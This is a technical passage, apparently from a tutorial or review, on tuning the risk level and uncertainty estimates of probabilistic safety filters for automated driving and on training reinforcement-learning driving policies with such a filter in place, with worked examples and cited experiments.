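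6. Run the filter on the same recorded or simulated traffic at several levels, such as 20%, 10%, 5% and 2%. At each level, record the interventions, the hardest braking, the smallest gaps and the steps without an admissible action. Keep the highest level that meets the safety target.

If the risk level is too low, the car brakes behind a lead car that is driving steadily, leaves gaps so long that other drivers keep cutting in, and does not merge where human drivers easily would. The solver also finds no admissible action in ordinary traffic, so the fallback manoeuvre takes over. If lowering the level further makes no difference, the filter has probably reached the physical limit.

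When the level is too high, the filter seldom intervenes but brakes hard when it does, because it left too little margin. Near misses then follow steps in which it passed the policy's action unchanged. If a constraint fails more often than $\varepsilon$ over many independent situations in which the car held the checked action for the full two seconds, the mean or covariance must be wrong, rather than the risk level, because the theorem rules out such a failure rate when both are correct.

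## Setting and checking the variance

In the car-following case, the standard deviation of the lead car's acceleration was assumed to be 1 m/s², and everything else was treated as exact. The filter's guarantee holds only if that number is right. A developer has to derive it from sensor data and recorded traffic, and needs a way to detect when it is wrong.

### Where the covariance comes from

Sensors misjudge where the lead car is and how fast it is moving. Its driver may do something the prediction module did not expect, and the ego car does not deliver exactly the acceleration that the filter requests. With $g$ for the measured gap, $c$ for the closing speed and $e$ for the error in the ego car's own acceleration, the requirement of 10 m after two seconds becomes

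$$u + e\ \le\ \frac{g-10}{2} - c + a_o .$$

A gap of 24 m and a closing speed of 3 m/s give back the earlier constraint, $u \le 4 + a_o$, when $e$ is zero. If the errors are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

$$\sigma^2 = \tfrac14\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2 .$$

The values in this table are invented but plausible.

| Source of error | Standard deviation | Contribution to $\sigma^2$ |
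|---|---|---|
| Measured gap | 0.5 m | 0.06 |
| Closing speed | 0.2 m/s | 0.04 |
| Lead driver's acceleration | 1 m/s² | 1.00 |
| Ego car's acceleration | 0.3 m/s² | 0.09 |

The total standard deviation is 1.09 m/s², which lowers the acceleration limit at a 10% risk level from +1.0 to +0.7 m/s². The other driver accounts for 84% of the variance, so a better radar would hardly change the margin.

The tracking software that combines the sensor readings usually reports a covariance with every estimate. The developer gets the variance for the driver by comparing old predictions with what the driver's car then did, and the variance for the ego car by comparing requested with delivered acceleration. *DRO-EDL-MPC* estimates the ego car's variance during driving by fitting a statistical model to the differences between its vehicle model and the car's behaviour over the last 50 steps.

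The differences between predictions and later measurements already include the sensor error, so adding the sensor's covariance counts that error twice. Errors from the same tracker are also often correlated, and treating them as independent can understate the variance. If the tracker overestimates the gap whenever it underestimates the closing speed, both errors make the situation look safer, and their joint contribution to the variance can rise from 0.10 to 0.20.

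### Growth over the horizon

A small error in speed becomes a large error in position if the prediction reaches far enough ahead. The standard tool for tracking this is the Kalman filter, which updates the covariance at each predicted step by

$$\Sigma_{k+1} = E\,\Sigma_k E^{\top} + \Sigma_w .$$

The matrix $E$ describes how the vehicle moves in one step, so it carries speed errors into position errors. The matrix $\Sigma_w$ adds the random changes during the step.

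Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour simulated a car merging in front of the ego car at 70 km/h. The other car's initial speed had a standard deviation of 1.1 m/s, and its speed then changed randomly by 0.2 m/s every 0.2 s. They planned 25 steps ahead and divided a 5% risk among the steps, which gives a Gaussian factor of 2.9. A robust filter with the same division of risk would need a factor of 22.3. With these values, the uncertainty along the road grows as follows.

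| Time ahead | Standard deviation of position | Gaussian margin | Robust margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.1 m | 3.3 m | 25 m |
| 2 s | 2.3 m | 6.7 m | 52 m |
| 3 s | 3.6 m | 10 m | 80 m |
| 5 s | 6.2 m | 18 m | 139 m |

This *open-loop* growth assumes that the car receives no new measurements during the five seconds, but it measures the other car's position every 0.2 s. With the stated sensor noise, the standard deviation of the speed estimate settles at about 0.5 m/s instead of rising to 1.5 m/s. In the simulation, the first plan was to brake and steer as hard as the limits allowed. The car replanned at every step with new measurements and made a gentler manoeuvre, with less than half the cost (1,766 against 3,785).

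A filter that rejects every action without a safe open-loop plan can bring the car to a halt in ordinary traffic, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Suppose both cars drive at 22 m/s, 30 m apart, and the lead car holds an unknown acceleration with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². At a 10% risk level, the margin is 6 m after two seconds and 37.5 m after five. The two-second check doesn't restrict the car, because there are 20 m to spare, but the five-second check requires it to brake at 1.4 m/s² even though the lead driver is doing nothing unusual.

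Planning for later reactions, as Nair and colleagues do, removes most of this caution. If the ego car copies the lead car's acceleration after a one-second delay, the uncertain part of the gap after five seconds shrinks from $12.5\,a_o$ to $4.5\,a_o$ and the margin from 37.5 m to 13.5 m, so the car can hold its speed. A designer who does not want to optimise such reactions can apply the chance constraint only to the first two seconds and rely on the stopping condition after that. Freezing the covariance after two seconds also avoids the halt, but the later constraints then no longer have a known risk level.

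### What a wrong mean or variance does

Suppose the true standard deviation is $r$ times the assumed one, and the true mean lies $m$ assumed standard deviations closer to danger than the predicted mean. By Cantelli's inequality, the worst-case probability of violation is then

$$\frac{1}{1+(\kappa-m)^2/r^2},$$

provided that $m$ is smaller than the tightening factor $\kappa$. The last column of the table shows, for comparison, a Gaussian filter in traffic whose errors really are Gaussian.

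| Mistake | Robust, ε = 10% | Robust, ε = 1% | Gaussian, ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| True standard deviation 1.5 times as large | 20% | 2.2% | 6% |
| True standard deviation twice as large | 31% | 3.9% | 12% |
| Mean wrong by one standard deviation | 20% | 1.2% | 9% |
| Both of the last two | 50% | 4.8% | 25% |

For the robust filter at a 10% risk level, an error of one standard deviation in the mean is as harmful as underestimating the standard deviation by a third. At 1%, the robust margin is almost ten standard deviations wide, so the same error in the mean hardly matters. The Gaussian filter is more sensitive to this error because its margin is narrow and the Gaussian tail probability rises steeply as the margin shrinks.

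A wide margin also hides mistakes in the assumed variance. If the errors are Gaussian, a robust filter with a 10% violation limit stays within that limit until the true standard deviation is 2.3 times the assumed one. A test drive with few violations therefore doesn't show that the assumed variance is right.

Setting the variance too high for safety's sake has a price as well. With a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s² and a risk level of 1%, the car-following constraint becomes

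$$u\ \le\ 4 - 9.95\cdot 1.5 = -10.9\ \text{m/s}^2 ,$$

which is more than tyres can deliver. If the car can brake at 6 m/s², an admissible action exists only while $\sigma$ is at most $10/\kappa(\varepsilon)$. That is 3.3 m/s² at a risk level of 10%, but only 1.005 m/s² at 1%. At the lower risk level, overestimating the standard deviation by 1% is enough to trigger the fallback manoeuvre.

### Estimating the moments from limited data

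Using an estimated mean as if it were exact breaks a Gaussian chance constraint half the time, as an earlier section showed with an example from Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour. Their remedy is to add a margin for the estimation error. For a single uncertain number with $N$ independent Gaussian samples, sample mean $\hat\mu$ and sample standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, the bounds are

$$|\mu-\hat\mu|\ \le\ t\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt N}, \qquad \sigma^2\ \le\ \frac{N-1}{q}\,\hat\sigma^2 ,$$

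where $t$ and $q$ are quantiles of Student's t and the chi-squared distribution with $N-1$ degrees of freedom. The filter uses the upper limit on $\sigma$ and adds the possible error of the mean. At 95% confidence for each bound, this gives the following values.

| Samples | Error of the mean, at most | True standard deviation, at most | Gaussian factor at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 $\hat\sigma$ | 1.83 $\hat\sigma$ | 5.0 |
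| 30 | 0.37 $\hat\sigma$ | 1.34 $\hat\sigma$ | 3.5 |
| 100 | 0.20 $\hat\sigma$ | 1.16 $\hat\sigma$ | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 $\hat\sigma$ | 1.05 $\hat\sigma$ | 2.5 |
| Known moments | 0 | $\sigma$ | 2.33 |

The method was tested on a simulated robot that had to pass two walls in uncertain positions, with a risk limit of 5%. The planner received 1,259 samples of each wall. The experiment was repeated 100 times, and every plan was checked against 100,000 new wall positions. Plans based on the exact moments violated the constraint about 4.8% of the time. Plans based on estimated moments, with the extra margin, violated it 1 to 2% of the time. The scenario approach, which avoids every sampled wall, had a violation rate of 0 to 1% but kept the robot further from its target. It also needed about 25,000 constraints, compared with 132 for the moment-based planner.

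*Using Uncertainty Data in Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning* (Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour, 2019) used an earlier version of the method that bounded the error of the whole covariance matrix. For the off-diagonal entries, it added the largest possible true value to the estimated one, and that sum doesn't shrink to zero however many samples there are. The later version bounds only the variance of the weighted sum in the constraint, and this bound does shrink to zero as the number of samples grows.

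Ren, Ahn and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty*, made the same change for the mean. In their intersection scenes, planners found an admissible plan with the new bound on the mean but not with the older one. A developer should therefore estimate the mean and standard deviation of the number that appears in the constraint, such as the room left after two seconds.

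All these bounds assume Gaussian samples, but drivers' behavior can be far from Gaussian. For example, a driver might brake at 8 m/s² once in a hundred times and otherwise hold his speed. A set of 100 recordings of this driver has a 37% chance of containing no braking, in which case the estimated standard deviation and the safety margin are both zero. Even with 1,000 recordings, the estimate is typically off by 16%, compared with 2% for Gaussian data.

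### Ambiguity sets that bound the moments

Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, proposed a model in which both the shape of the distribution and its moments are uncertain. Their ambiguity set contains every distribution that satisfies

$$(\mathbb{E}[\xi]-\hat\mu)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbb{E}[\xi]-\hat\mu)\ \le\ \gamma_1, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(\xi-\hat\mu)(\xi-\hat\mu)^{\top}\big]\ \preceq\ \gamma_2\,\hat\Sigma .$$

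The first condition keeps the true mean within $\sqrt{\gamma_1}$ estimated standard deviations of the estimated mean. The second limits the mean squared deviation from that estimate to $\gamma_2$ times the estimated variance, in every direction.

The tightening factor for this set follows from Cantelli's inequality. If the true mean lies $m$ standard deviations closer to danger, the second condition leaves at most $\gamma_2 - m^2$ for the variance. The filter then has to allow for

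$$m + \kappa(\varepsilon)\sqrt{\gamma_2 - m^2}$$

standard deviations. A larger error in the mean raises the first term but leaves less for the second. The expression is largest at $m = \sqrt{\varepsilon\gamma_2}$, or at $\sqrt{\gamma_1}$ if the set doesn't allow so large an error. Inserting these values gives the result that Zhang, Jiang and Shen (2016), in *Ambiguous Chance-Constrained Binary Programs under Mean-Covariance Information*, prove for random vectors:

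$$\kappa' = \begin{cases}\sqrt{\gamma_1} + \kappa(\varepsilon)\sqrt{\gamma_2-\gamma_1} & \text{if } \gamma_1 \le \varepsilon\gamma_2,\\[4pt] \sqrt{\gamma_2/\varepsilon} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The constraint keeps its second-order cone form, so allowing for uncertain moments adds nothing to the solving time.

Suppose the mean may be wrong by up to 0.2 standard deviations and the mean squared deviation may be up to 40% larger than estimated, so $\gamma_1 = 0.04$ and $\gamma_2 = 1.4$. At a risk level of 10%, the factor rises from 3 to 3.7 and the acceleration limit in the car-following case falls from +1.0 to +0.3 m/s². At 1%, the factor rises from 9.95 to 11.8 and the limit falls from −6 to −7.8 m/s².

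To choose the two parameters, the same paper suggests splitting the data into halves, computing the moments of each, and making the set built on the first half large enough to contain the second half's moments. In driving data, the halves should come from different days or places, because neighbouring frames of one drive are almost identical. A single split can also make the parameters too small by chance, so it is safer to repeat the procedure and keep the largest values.

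Zhang, Hadji and Lisser tested a set of this kind in *Distributionally Robust Optimization of Adaptive Cruise Control Under Uncertainty*. They planned two seconds of acceleration commands for a car following a lead car whose measured position had a standard deviation of 1 m. The gap had to stay above 10 m, with a risk level of 10% at each moment.

| Planner | Margin | Scenarios without any violation |
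|---|---|---|
| Treats measurements as exact | 0 m | 50 of 100 |
| Known mean and variance | 3 m | 98 of 100 |
| Bounded mean and variance, $\gamma_1=\gamma_2=5$ | 8.9 m | 100 of 100 |

Most of the benefit came from the first 3 m. The difference between 98 and 100 could be due to chance, and the study does not report how much the larger margin lengthened the gaps. That margin is also larger than necessary, because its factor, $\sqrt{\gamma_1}+\kappa\sqrt{\gamma_2}$, combines the largest error in the mean with the largest variance, and no distribution in the set has both. The exact factor gives a margin of 7.1 m.

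### A variance that follows the situation

A single variance for all traffic can be correct on average but wrong for each type of traffic. Suppose the lead car's acceleration has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² in steady traffic, which makes up 90% of the driving, and 2.8 m/s² near slip roads. The pooled data have a standard deviation of 1 m/s². At a risk level of 10%, a filter using the pooled value limits the ego car's acceleration to +1.0 m/s² in steady traffic, although +2.5 m/s² would meet the constraint. Near slip roads, the same filter allows a worst-case violation probability of 46%.

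The simplest remedy is a table with one variance for each type of situation. *DRO-EDL-MPC* instead takes the uncertainty from the perception network in each scene. It uses *evidential deep learning*, in which the network outputs four numbers for each coordinate of an obstacle's position. Together, these numbers describe a distribution over possible means and variances. The planner can use this distribution to compute data uncertainty, which is the noise in the measurements, and model uncertainty, which is large when the input is unlike the network's training data.

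The ambiguity set contains the Gaussian distributions whose mean and variance lie in a region that holds 90% of this distribution. To keep the problem easy to solve, the planner encloses the region in a rectangle and reads its edges from a precomputed table. It then enlarges the obstacle in each direction by half the range of possible means plus 1.75 times the largest possible standard deviation. The factor 1.75 limits the average of the worst 10% of cases for a Gaussian distribution.

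The test used a stationary obstacle in CARLA, a driving simulator. The network had learned only from images and laser scans of cars. The obstacle was a car in the easy scenario and a motorcycle in the hard one, where the laser scanner also sat at a different height than in training. Each method drove 100 runs in each scenario, and no method hit the car.

| Constraint | Car: reached goal | Car: closest distance | Motorcycle: reached goal | Motorcycle: collisions | Motorcycle: closest distance |
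|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single position estimate | 100% | 2.6 m | 0% | 100% | – |
| CVaR, from five predictions | 93% | 5.5 m | 72% | 28% | 6.8 m |
| CVaR, Wasserstein ball of fixed radius | 29% | 7.7 m | 65% | 2% | 11.4 m |
| DRO-EDL-MPC | 100% | 5.0 m | 95% | 2% | 8.0 m |

The distances are averages over successful runs, measured to the estimated centre of the obstacle. The planner with the adaptive set stayed 3 m farther from the motorcycle than from the car. It was as safe as the planner with the fixed Wasserstein ball and completed far more runs. Part of the ball's poor result comes from an approximation that often left the solver without a solution, rather than from its fixed size. The comparison also lacks a planner with a fixed variance, which would have been the most direct test. To stay 8 m from the motorcycle, such a planner would have had to stay about 8 m from the car as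 well.

The obstacles stood still, so the experiment covers uncertainty about where an object is but not about what a driver will do. It also depends on the network's variance rising when an object is unfamiliar. A motorcycle is obviously different from a car, but with a subtler difference the network might make a wrong prediction with low variance. In a filter, a variance that changes from frame to frame can also make the brakes switch rapidly on and off. A designer can reduce this by letting the variance rise immediately but fall slowly.

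### Drivers who may yield or not

A driver at a junction often makes one of two different manoeuvres. If a single mean and covariance describe both, the mean is a trajectory between them that nobody drives, and the covariance mostly reflects the distance between the two.

Suppose the lead car either brakes at 2 m/s² to turn off or holds its speed, each with probability one half, and its acceleration has a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s² within each case. Across both cases, its acceleration has a mean of −1 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1.04 m/s². The filter can use these pooled moments or impose the chance constraint separately for each case.

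| Highest permitted acceleration | ε = 10% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled mean and covariance | −0.1 m/s² | −7.4 m/s² |
| Separate constraint for each case | +1.1 m/s² | −1.0 m/s² |

The pooled filter at 1% performs an emergency stop to guard against braking of more than 11 m/s², which neither kind of driver would attempt. With separate constraints, the braking case sets the limit. Because both cases have the same risk level, the total risk stays within $\varepsilon$ whatever their probabilities, so the prediction module doesn't have to estimate those probabilities accurately.

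A *Gaussian mixture model* describes such behaviour with several Gaussian distributions, called modes, each with its own probability. Ren and colleagues compared it with a single Gaussian in two intersection scenes from nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. A prediction network generated possible paths for the other cars and labelled each path with its mode. An oncoming car had three modes in one scene and two in the other. All four of their planners found an admissible plan in both scenes with the mixture model, but none did in either scene with a single Gaussian. Dividing the risk unequally between the modes improved the plans only slightly.

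The risk limit was 5%, but the plans violated the constraint in at most 0.33% of 100,000 new predictions. These predictions came from the same network as the samples used for planning, so the result confirms the mathematics but doesn't show whether the predictions are accurate. Computing a plan took up to 1.5 s for three of the planners and 4.25 s for the most cautious one, far too long for a filter that runs ten times a second. To run that fast, the filter would have to fix in advance which side of each car to stay on.

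Mixtures also need more data. If 50 of 1,000 recordings show a rare mode, that mode's standard deviation could be 25% larger than estimated. And a driver who hesitates, slowing down without stopping, may fit none of the modes.

### Checks on logged data

The basic tool is the *standardised error*. For each logged prediction, subtract the predicted mean from what happened and divide by the predicted standard deviation:

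$$z = \frac{n^{\top}(p_o-\bar p_o)}{\sqrt{n^{\top}\Sigma\,n}} .$$

Here $p_o$ is the other car's later position, $\bar p_o$ and $\Sigma$ are its predicted mean and covariance, and $n$ is the normal of the half-plane. A positive $z$ means the other car ended up closer to the ego car than predicted. The check uses the other car's position rather than the gap because the gap also depends on how the ego car reacted.

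If the moments are right, $z$ averages 0 and $z^2$ averages 1. An average $z$ of 0.5 means the predictions are too optimistic by half a standard deviation. If the mean is right, an average $z^2$ of 4 means the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one.

The averages have to be computed separately for each type of situation. In the slip-road example, $z^2$ averages 1.0 over all the data, but 0.25 in steady traffic and 7.75 near slip roads. They also have to be separate for each prediction time. Suppose a prediction module assumes that the lead car's acceleration changes at random from moment to moment, while real drivers hold theirs for several seconds. If the developer has tuned the module to be right half a second ahead, the errors grow like this:

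| Time ahead | Average $z^2$ | Worst-case violation of a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1 | 10% |
| 1 s | 2 | 18% |
| 2 s | 4 | 31% |
| 4 s | 8 | 47% |

*Coverage* is the share of errors that stay within a given number of standard deviations, and it is used to test the assumed shape of the distribution. The table gives the largest share of errors that may lie beyond each number of standard deviations in the dangerous direction.

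| Assumed shape | Beyond 2σ | Beyond 3σ | Beyond 5σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.3% | 0.13% | 0.00003% |
| Unimodal | 8.9% | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Any | 20% | 10% | 3.8% |

If 1% of the logged errors lie beyond three standard deviations, the Gaussian factor is too small, but the unimodal one may still be adequate. The last row can't fail once the averages of $z$ and $z^2$ are right, because Cantelli's inequality also holds for the logged errors. A filter that assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution therefore only needs those two averages checked.

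Estimates of the variance are less precise for groups with fewer encounters. With the chi-squared interval that Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour use, an average $z^2$ of 1 from 100 independent encounters is compatible with a true standard deviation between 0.88 and 1.16 times the assumed one. With 20 encounters, the range is 0.76 to 1.46. Real errors have longer tails than Gaussian ones, which makes these ranges wider. A developer can estimate the wider ranges by repeatedly drawing whole encounters at random from the log and recomputing the averages.

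When a group fails, the developer should correct the mean first. Raising the variance to cover a biased prediction widens the margin in both directions and affects every later use of that covariance. After correcting the mean, the developer should multiply the group's predicted variance by the remaining average $z^2$, then check the corrected values on recordings not used for the correction.

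## Training the driving policy with the filter in place

In the car-following case, the policy proposes +1.5 m/s² and the filter reduces this to +1.0 m/s². Once trained, the policy will make the same proposal whenever the situation recurs. A developer can accept this, or train with the filter running so that the policy adapts to the corrections. During such training, the developer can also penalise each correction in the reward, or pass gradients through the filter's optimisation problem.

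### Adding the filter after training

A policy trained without the filter learns to drive a car that carries out every command. Suppose it has learned to merge into gaps of 12 m, and the filter then blocks such merges. The policy never had to deal with a gap it couldn't enter, so it may propose the same merge at every step until the slip road ends. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites several studies that reported policies repeatedly proposing unsafe actions in this way. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) found that a small drone's policy trained without a filter followed its path poorly once they added one, while a policy trained with the filter flew more smoothly.

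Jun and Joa prove a limit on how much return a filter can cost. Let $J(\pi)$ be the nominal policy's expected return, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, and let $J(\tilde\pi)$ be the return of the same policy behind the filter. The *advantage* of an action is its expected return minus the policy's average from that state, and $A_{\max}$ is the largest size it can have. If the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the filtered and nominal distributions of actions is at most $\delta$ in every state, then

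$$J(\tilde\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi) - \frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\delta} .$$

The proof first uses Pinsker's inequality to show that the two policies' probabilities for any set of actions differ by at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. It then converts this into a limit on the change in return, using the performance difference lemma, which states that the difference between two policies' returns is the discounted sum of the advantages of the new policy's actions.

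This bound is of little practical use. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can have a discounted return above 100. If $A_{\max}$ is 1, the bound allows a loss of 1,400 at a divergence of only 0.01. The bound also assumes that $\delta$ is finite, which is false for ordinary projection. The filter sends exactly +1.0 m/s² whenever the policy proposes more, but a policy that draws from a smooth distribution proposes exactly +1.0 with probability zero, so the divergence is infinite.

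The same lemma gives a more useful bound. The nominal policy's own proposals have an average advantage of zero, so only the replaced actions contribute, and each replacement lowers the advantage by at most $2A_{\max}$:

$$J(\pi) - J(\tilde\pi)\ \le\ 2A_{\max}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,I_t\Big],$$

where $I_t$ is 1 if the filter intervenes at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. If it intervenes in 1% of steps, the loss in the example is at most 2 out of 100. A developer can estimate the intervention rate from a log, and if it is this low, retraining has little to gain.

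### Training with the filter running

When the filter runs during training, the simulator executes the corrected action and the policy learns to drive with the filter in place. It can learn, for example, to adjust its speed early for a gap that the filter will accept. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* argues that a policy trained with a filter can eventually perform as well as the best policy that respects the constraint. A cautious constraint can still lower performance, and the result doesn't establish how quickly an algorithm will find the best policy.

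Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also use the filter to choose starting states. They draw a state at random, check whether the filter can find a safe plan from it, and draw again if it can't. This would exclude the earlier case of a car at 30 m/s with stationary traffic 60 m ahead, where a crash is already unavoidable.

The filter must have the same settings in training as on the road. When both cars drive at the same speed, the filter from the car-following case lets the ego car hold its speed only if the gap is at least $10 + 2\kappa(\varepsilon)$ metres, which is 16 m at a risk level of 10% and 30 m at 1%. If a policy has learned to follow at 16 m and the developer then lowers the risk level to 1%, the filter makes the car brake at 7 m/s². Training with the filter therefore loses some of the modularity that makes a separate filter attractive, because changing the filter may require a new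 policy.

The policy also needs the information that the filter uses. In the slip-road example, a filter with a separate variance for each type of traffic limits the acceleration to +2.5 m/s² in steady traffic and −4.4 m/s² near slip roads. Without the variance, or an input that reveals it, the policy can't predict the filter's correction.

#### Which action to store

RL algorithms learn from recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. When the filter intervenes, the developer has to decide whether to record the proposed or the corrected action.

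Algorithms that learn only from the current policy's actions, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), need the developer to record the action the policy proposed. Suppose the policy draws its proposals from a Gaussian distribution with mean +1.5 m/s². The algorithm moves this mean towards actions that turned out better than expected and away from those that turned out worse. If the filter lowers a proposal to its limit of +1.0 m/s² and the developer records that value instead of the proposal, a disappointing result pushes the mean away from +1.0 m/s² and further above the limit.

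Algorithms that can learn from other controllers' data, such as soft actor-critic, can record either the policy's proposed action or the filter's corrected one. Recording the corrected action treats the filter as an expert driver. These records stay valid if the filter changes during training because they describe what the car did, whereas a proposal of +1.5 m/s² may have a different result under the new filter. But if only corrected actions are recorded, the *critic*, the network that estimates each action's return, receives no data about actions above the filter's limit. It may wrongly estimate a high return for +3 m/s², and the policy will then learn to propose it.

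Kamran and colleagues ended the training episode at every intervention instead of replacing the recorded action, because their emergency manoeuvre was not necessarily one of the three actions available to the policy.

### How the projection removes the gradient

Suppose the best acceleration in the car-following case is +0.3 m/s², because a gentler approach avoids hard braking two seconds later. Let the return of an executed action $a$ be $-(a-0.3)^2$. The filter turns proposals of +1.5, +3 and +5 m/s² into +1.0, so all three have a return of −0.49. A critic that has learned these returns correctly is flat above +1.0, so its slope does not push the policy from +1.5 towards +0.3. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

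Random exploration helps if the policy is close to the limit. If the proposed accelerations have a mean of +1.5 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s², about 5% of them fall below +1.0 m/s², and the algorithm learns from these that gentler acceleration is better. With a mean of +2.5 m/s² and the same standard deviation, only about one proposal in 3.5 million falls below +1.0 m/s².

With acceleration and steering, the gradient disappears in one direction only. The previous formula for correcting an action that breaks a single constraint, $g^{\top}u \le \gamma_0$, has the derivative

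$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial u_{\text{nom}}} = I - \frac{W^{-1}g\,g^{\top}}{g^{\top}W^{-1}g} .$$

Multiplying this matrix by $W^{-1}g$ gives zero, so the policy gets no signal about how far to retreat from the limit. It still gets a signal about moving along the limit, so it can learn to replace some of the braking with steering. If the corrected action lies in a corner where two constraints meet, the policy gets no signal in either direction.

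#### Relying on the filter

Because training doesn't penalize excessive proposals, a policy can learn to output full throttle and let the filter set the speed. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that such a policy may perform badly without its filter but don't consider this a problem if the filter is always present. On the road, the filter can time out or fail to find an admissible action. A policy that relies on it also keeps the car at the edge of the permitted region, where the chance constraint allows violations with probability up to $\varepsilon$. A more moderate policy spends most of its time well inside that region and is safer with the same filter.

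### Penalising corrections

The usual remedy for aliasing is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$r' = r - w\,\lVert u_{\text{nom}}-u\rVert^2 .$$

A penalty that grows with the size of the correction makes the return fall as a proposed acceleration rises further above the limit, which restores the slope. A fixed penalty for every intervention does not restore it, because proposals of +1.5 and +5 m/s² receive the same penalty. In the drone experiments, penalizing the squared size of the correction worked best. Markgraf and colleagues also report that penalties proportional to the correction have often outperformed fixed ones.

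The slope of the squared penalty shrinks to zero at the limit, so in an exact calculation the policy in the example would approach +1.0 m/s² from above and never go below it, although the best action is +0.3 m/s². Exploration or a slightly inaccurate critic usually pushes the policy below the limit.

In theory, the penalty doesn't worsen the best possible driving, because a policy can propose the corrected action itself and drive the same way without a penalty. In practice, if exploration makes the proposals vary randomly around the limit, half of them incur a penalty, so the policy learns to stay somewhat below it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues acknowledge that the weight $w$ affects the result and that the policy isn't guaranteed to always propose safe actions.

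#### Evidence from intersections

Kamran and colleagues gave their driving policy a reward of 1 for crossing or merging at an intersection and $-\lambda$ for an action that failed the safety check. The failed action also ended the episode, so the policy couldn't recover through a correction. If the discount factor is 0.99 per step of 0.3 s, waiting ten seconds reduces the value of reaching the goal to 0.72. Waiting is then worthwhile if entering now has more than a 14% chance of failing the check with $\lambda = 1$, or more than a 2.5% chance with $\lambda = 10$.

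Because the check used worst-case assumptions about other drivers, an ordinary RL policy trained with $\lambda = 1$ became very slow. The table compares it with the paper's adjustable distributional policy, trained with the same reward, when about 30% of other drivers yielded. Interference is the sum of squared emergency jerk (rate of change of acceleration) per drive.

| Policy | Exact sensors: time | Exact sensors: interference | Noisy sensors: time | Noisy sensors: interference |
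|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest action that passes the check | 7.7 s | 83.6 | 7.8 s | 92.3 |
| Ordinary RL | 20.0 s | 10.8 | 21.4 s | 14.2 |
| Distributional RL, fastest setting | 9.8 s | 25.0 | 8.8 s | 43.1 |
| Distributional RL, gentlest setting | 11.7 s | 10.0 | 11.1 s | 25.5 |

No policy collided. The first row, a simple rule without learning, shows how uncomfortable the ride is when a policy relies on the check. With exact sensors, the gentlest distributional setting needed no more interference than ordinary RL and crossed 8 seconds sooner. With noisy sensors, it was still faster than ordinary RL but needed more interference. Kamran and colleagues chose the two settings from ten after seeing the results, which biases the comparison toward the distributional policy. They also did not test a policy trained without the check, so the experiment shows how to train with penalties but not whether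 training with the check is better.

#### Evidence from a power grid

Nguyen and Choi trained a soft actor-critic agent to regulate voltage with their distributionally robust filter in place. The reward subtracted the power lost in the grid and the unsquared size of each filter correction. They built the Wasserstein ball from 50 samples and set the risk level to 10%.

In the smaller of two simulated grids, the agent trained with the filter violated constraints an average of 5.3 times during training. The same algorithm without the filter violated them 1,086 times, and a version that learned the constraints violated them 1,029 times. After training, none of the three agents violated a constraint in a ten-day test. Compared with the unfiltered agent, the filtered one lost 0.7% more power in the smaller grid and 3.6% more in the larger.

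The main benefit was safer training, which matters when an agent learns on real equipment but much less when a driving policy learns in a simulator, where crashes harm nobody. The study also drew its error samples from the same simulated uncertainty it used in testing, so it did not show whether the ambiguity set protects against a change in distribution.

### Differentiating through the filter

The developer can make the filter the last layer of the policy instead of relying on the critic to learn the filter's effect. The critic then evaluates corrected actions, and the algorithm multiplies the critic's slope with respect to the corrected action by the derivative of the projection. Software computes that derivative by differentiating the equations that hold at the optimum of the filter's problem and solving the resulting linear system. This adds computation because each training update must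 solve and differentiate the filter's problem for every recorded step in the batch.

Differentiating through the filter doesn't remove aliasing, because the projection's derivative is exactly zero in the direction of the correction. Markgraf and colleagues find that aliasing does more harm with this approach than when the filter is part of the simulated environment. In the latter case, a critic network learns the filter's effect from data. Its output is never perfectly flat, and its small errors can leave a useful slope. Markgraf and colleagues also prove that the best achievable return is the same in both arrangements. For basic algorithms with random policies that estimate only the value of each state, even the training updates are identical. The proof doesn't cover PPO or soft actor-critic, the algorithms most common in driving research.

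A penalty helps here too. In one of their examples, adding the squared correction directly to the policy's training loss brought the policy only to the edge of the safe set, as in the calculation above. They therefore propose training a second critic to predict future penalties, which works much like a penalty in the reward. With such improvements, the differentiable filter did as well as the alternative or better in several of their test environments.

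Chriat and Sun (2023), in *Distributionally Safe Reinforcement Learning under Model Uncertainty*, instead use the derivative to train the policy against an increasingly harmful disturbance. Their filter is a quadratic program with a control barrier function, and the disturbance, which is unknown, acts on the vehicle. During training, they record the proposed and corrected actions. After each episode, they calculate how the disturbance affects the corrected actions and, through them, the return. They then change the disturbance to lower the return, keeping the disturbance within a ball that represents the permitted shift in distribution.

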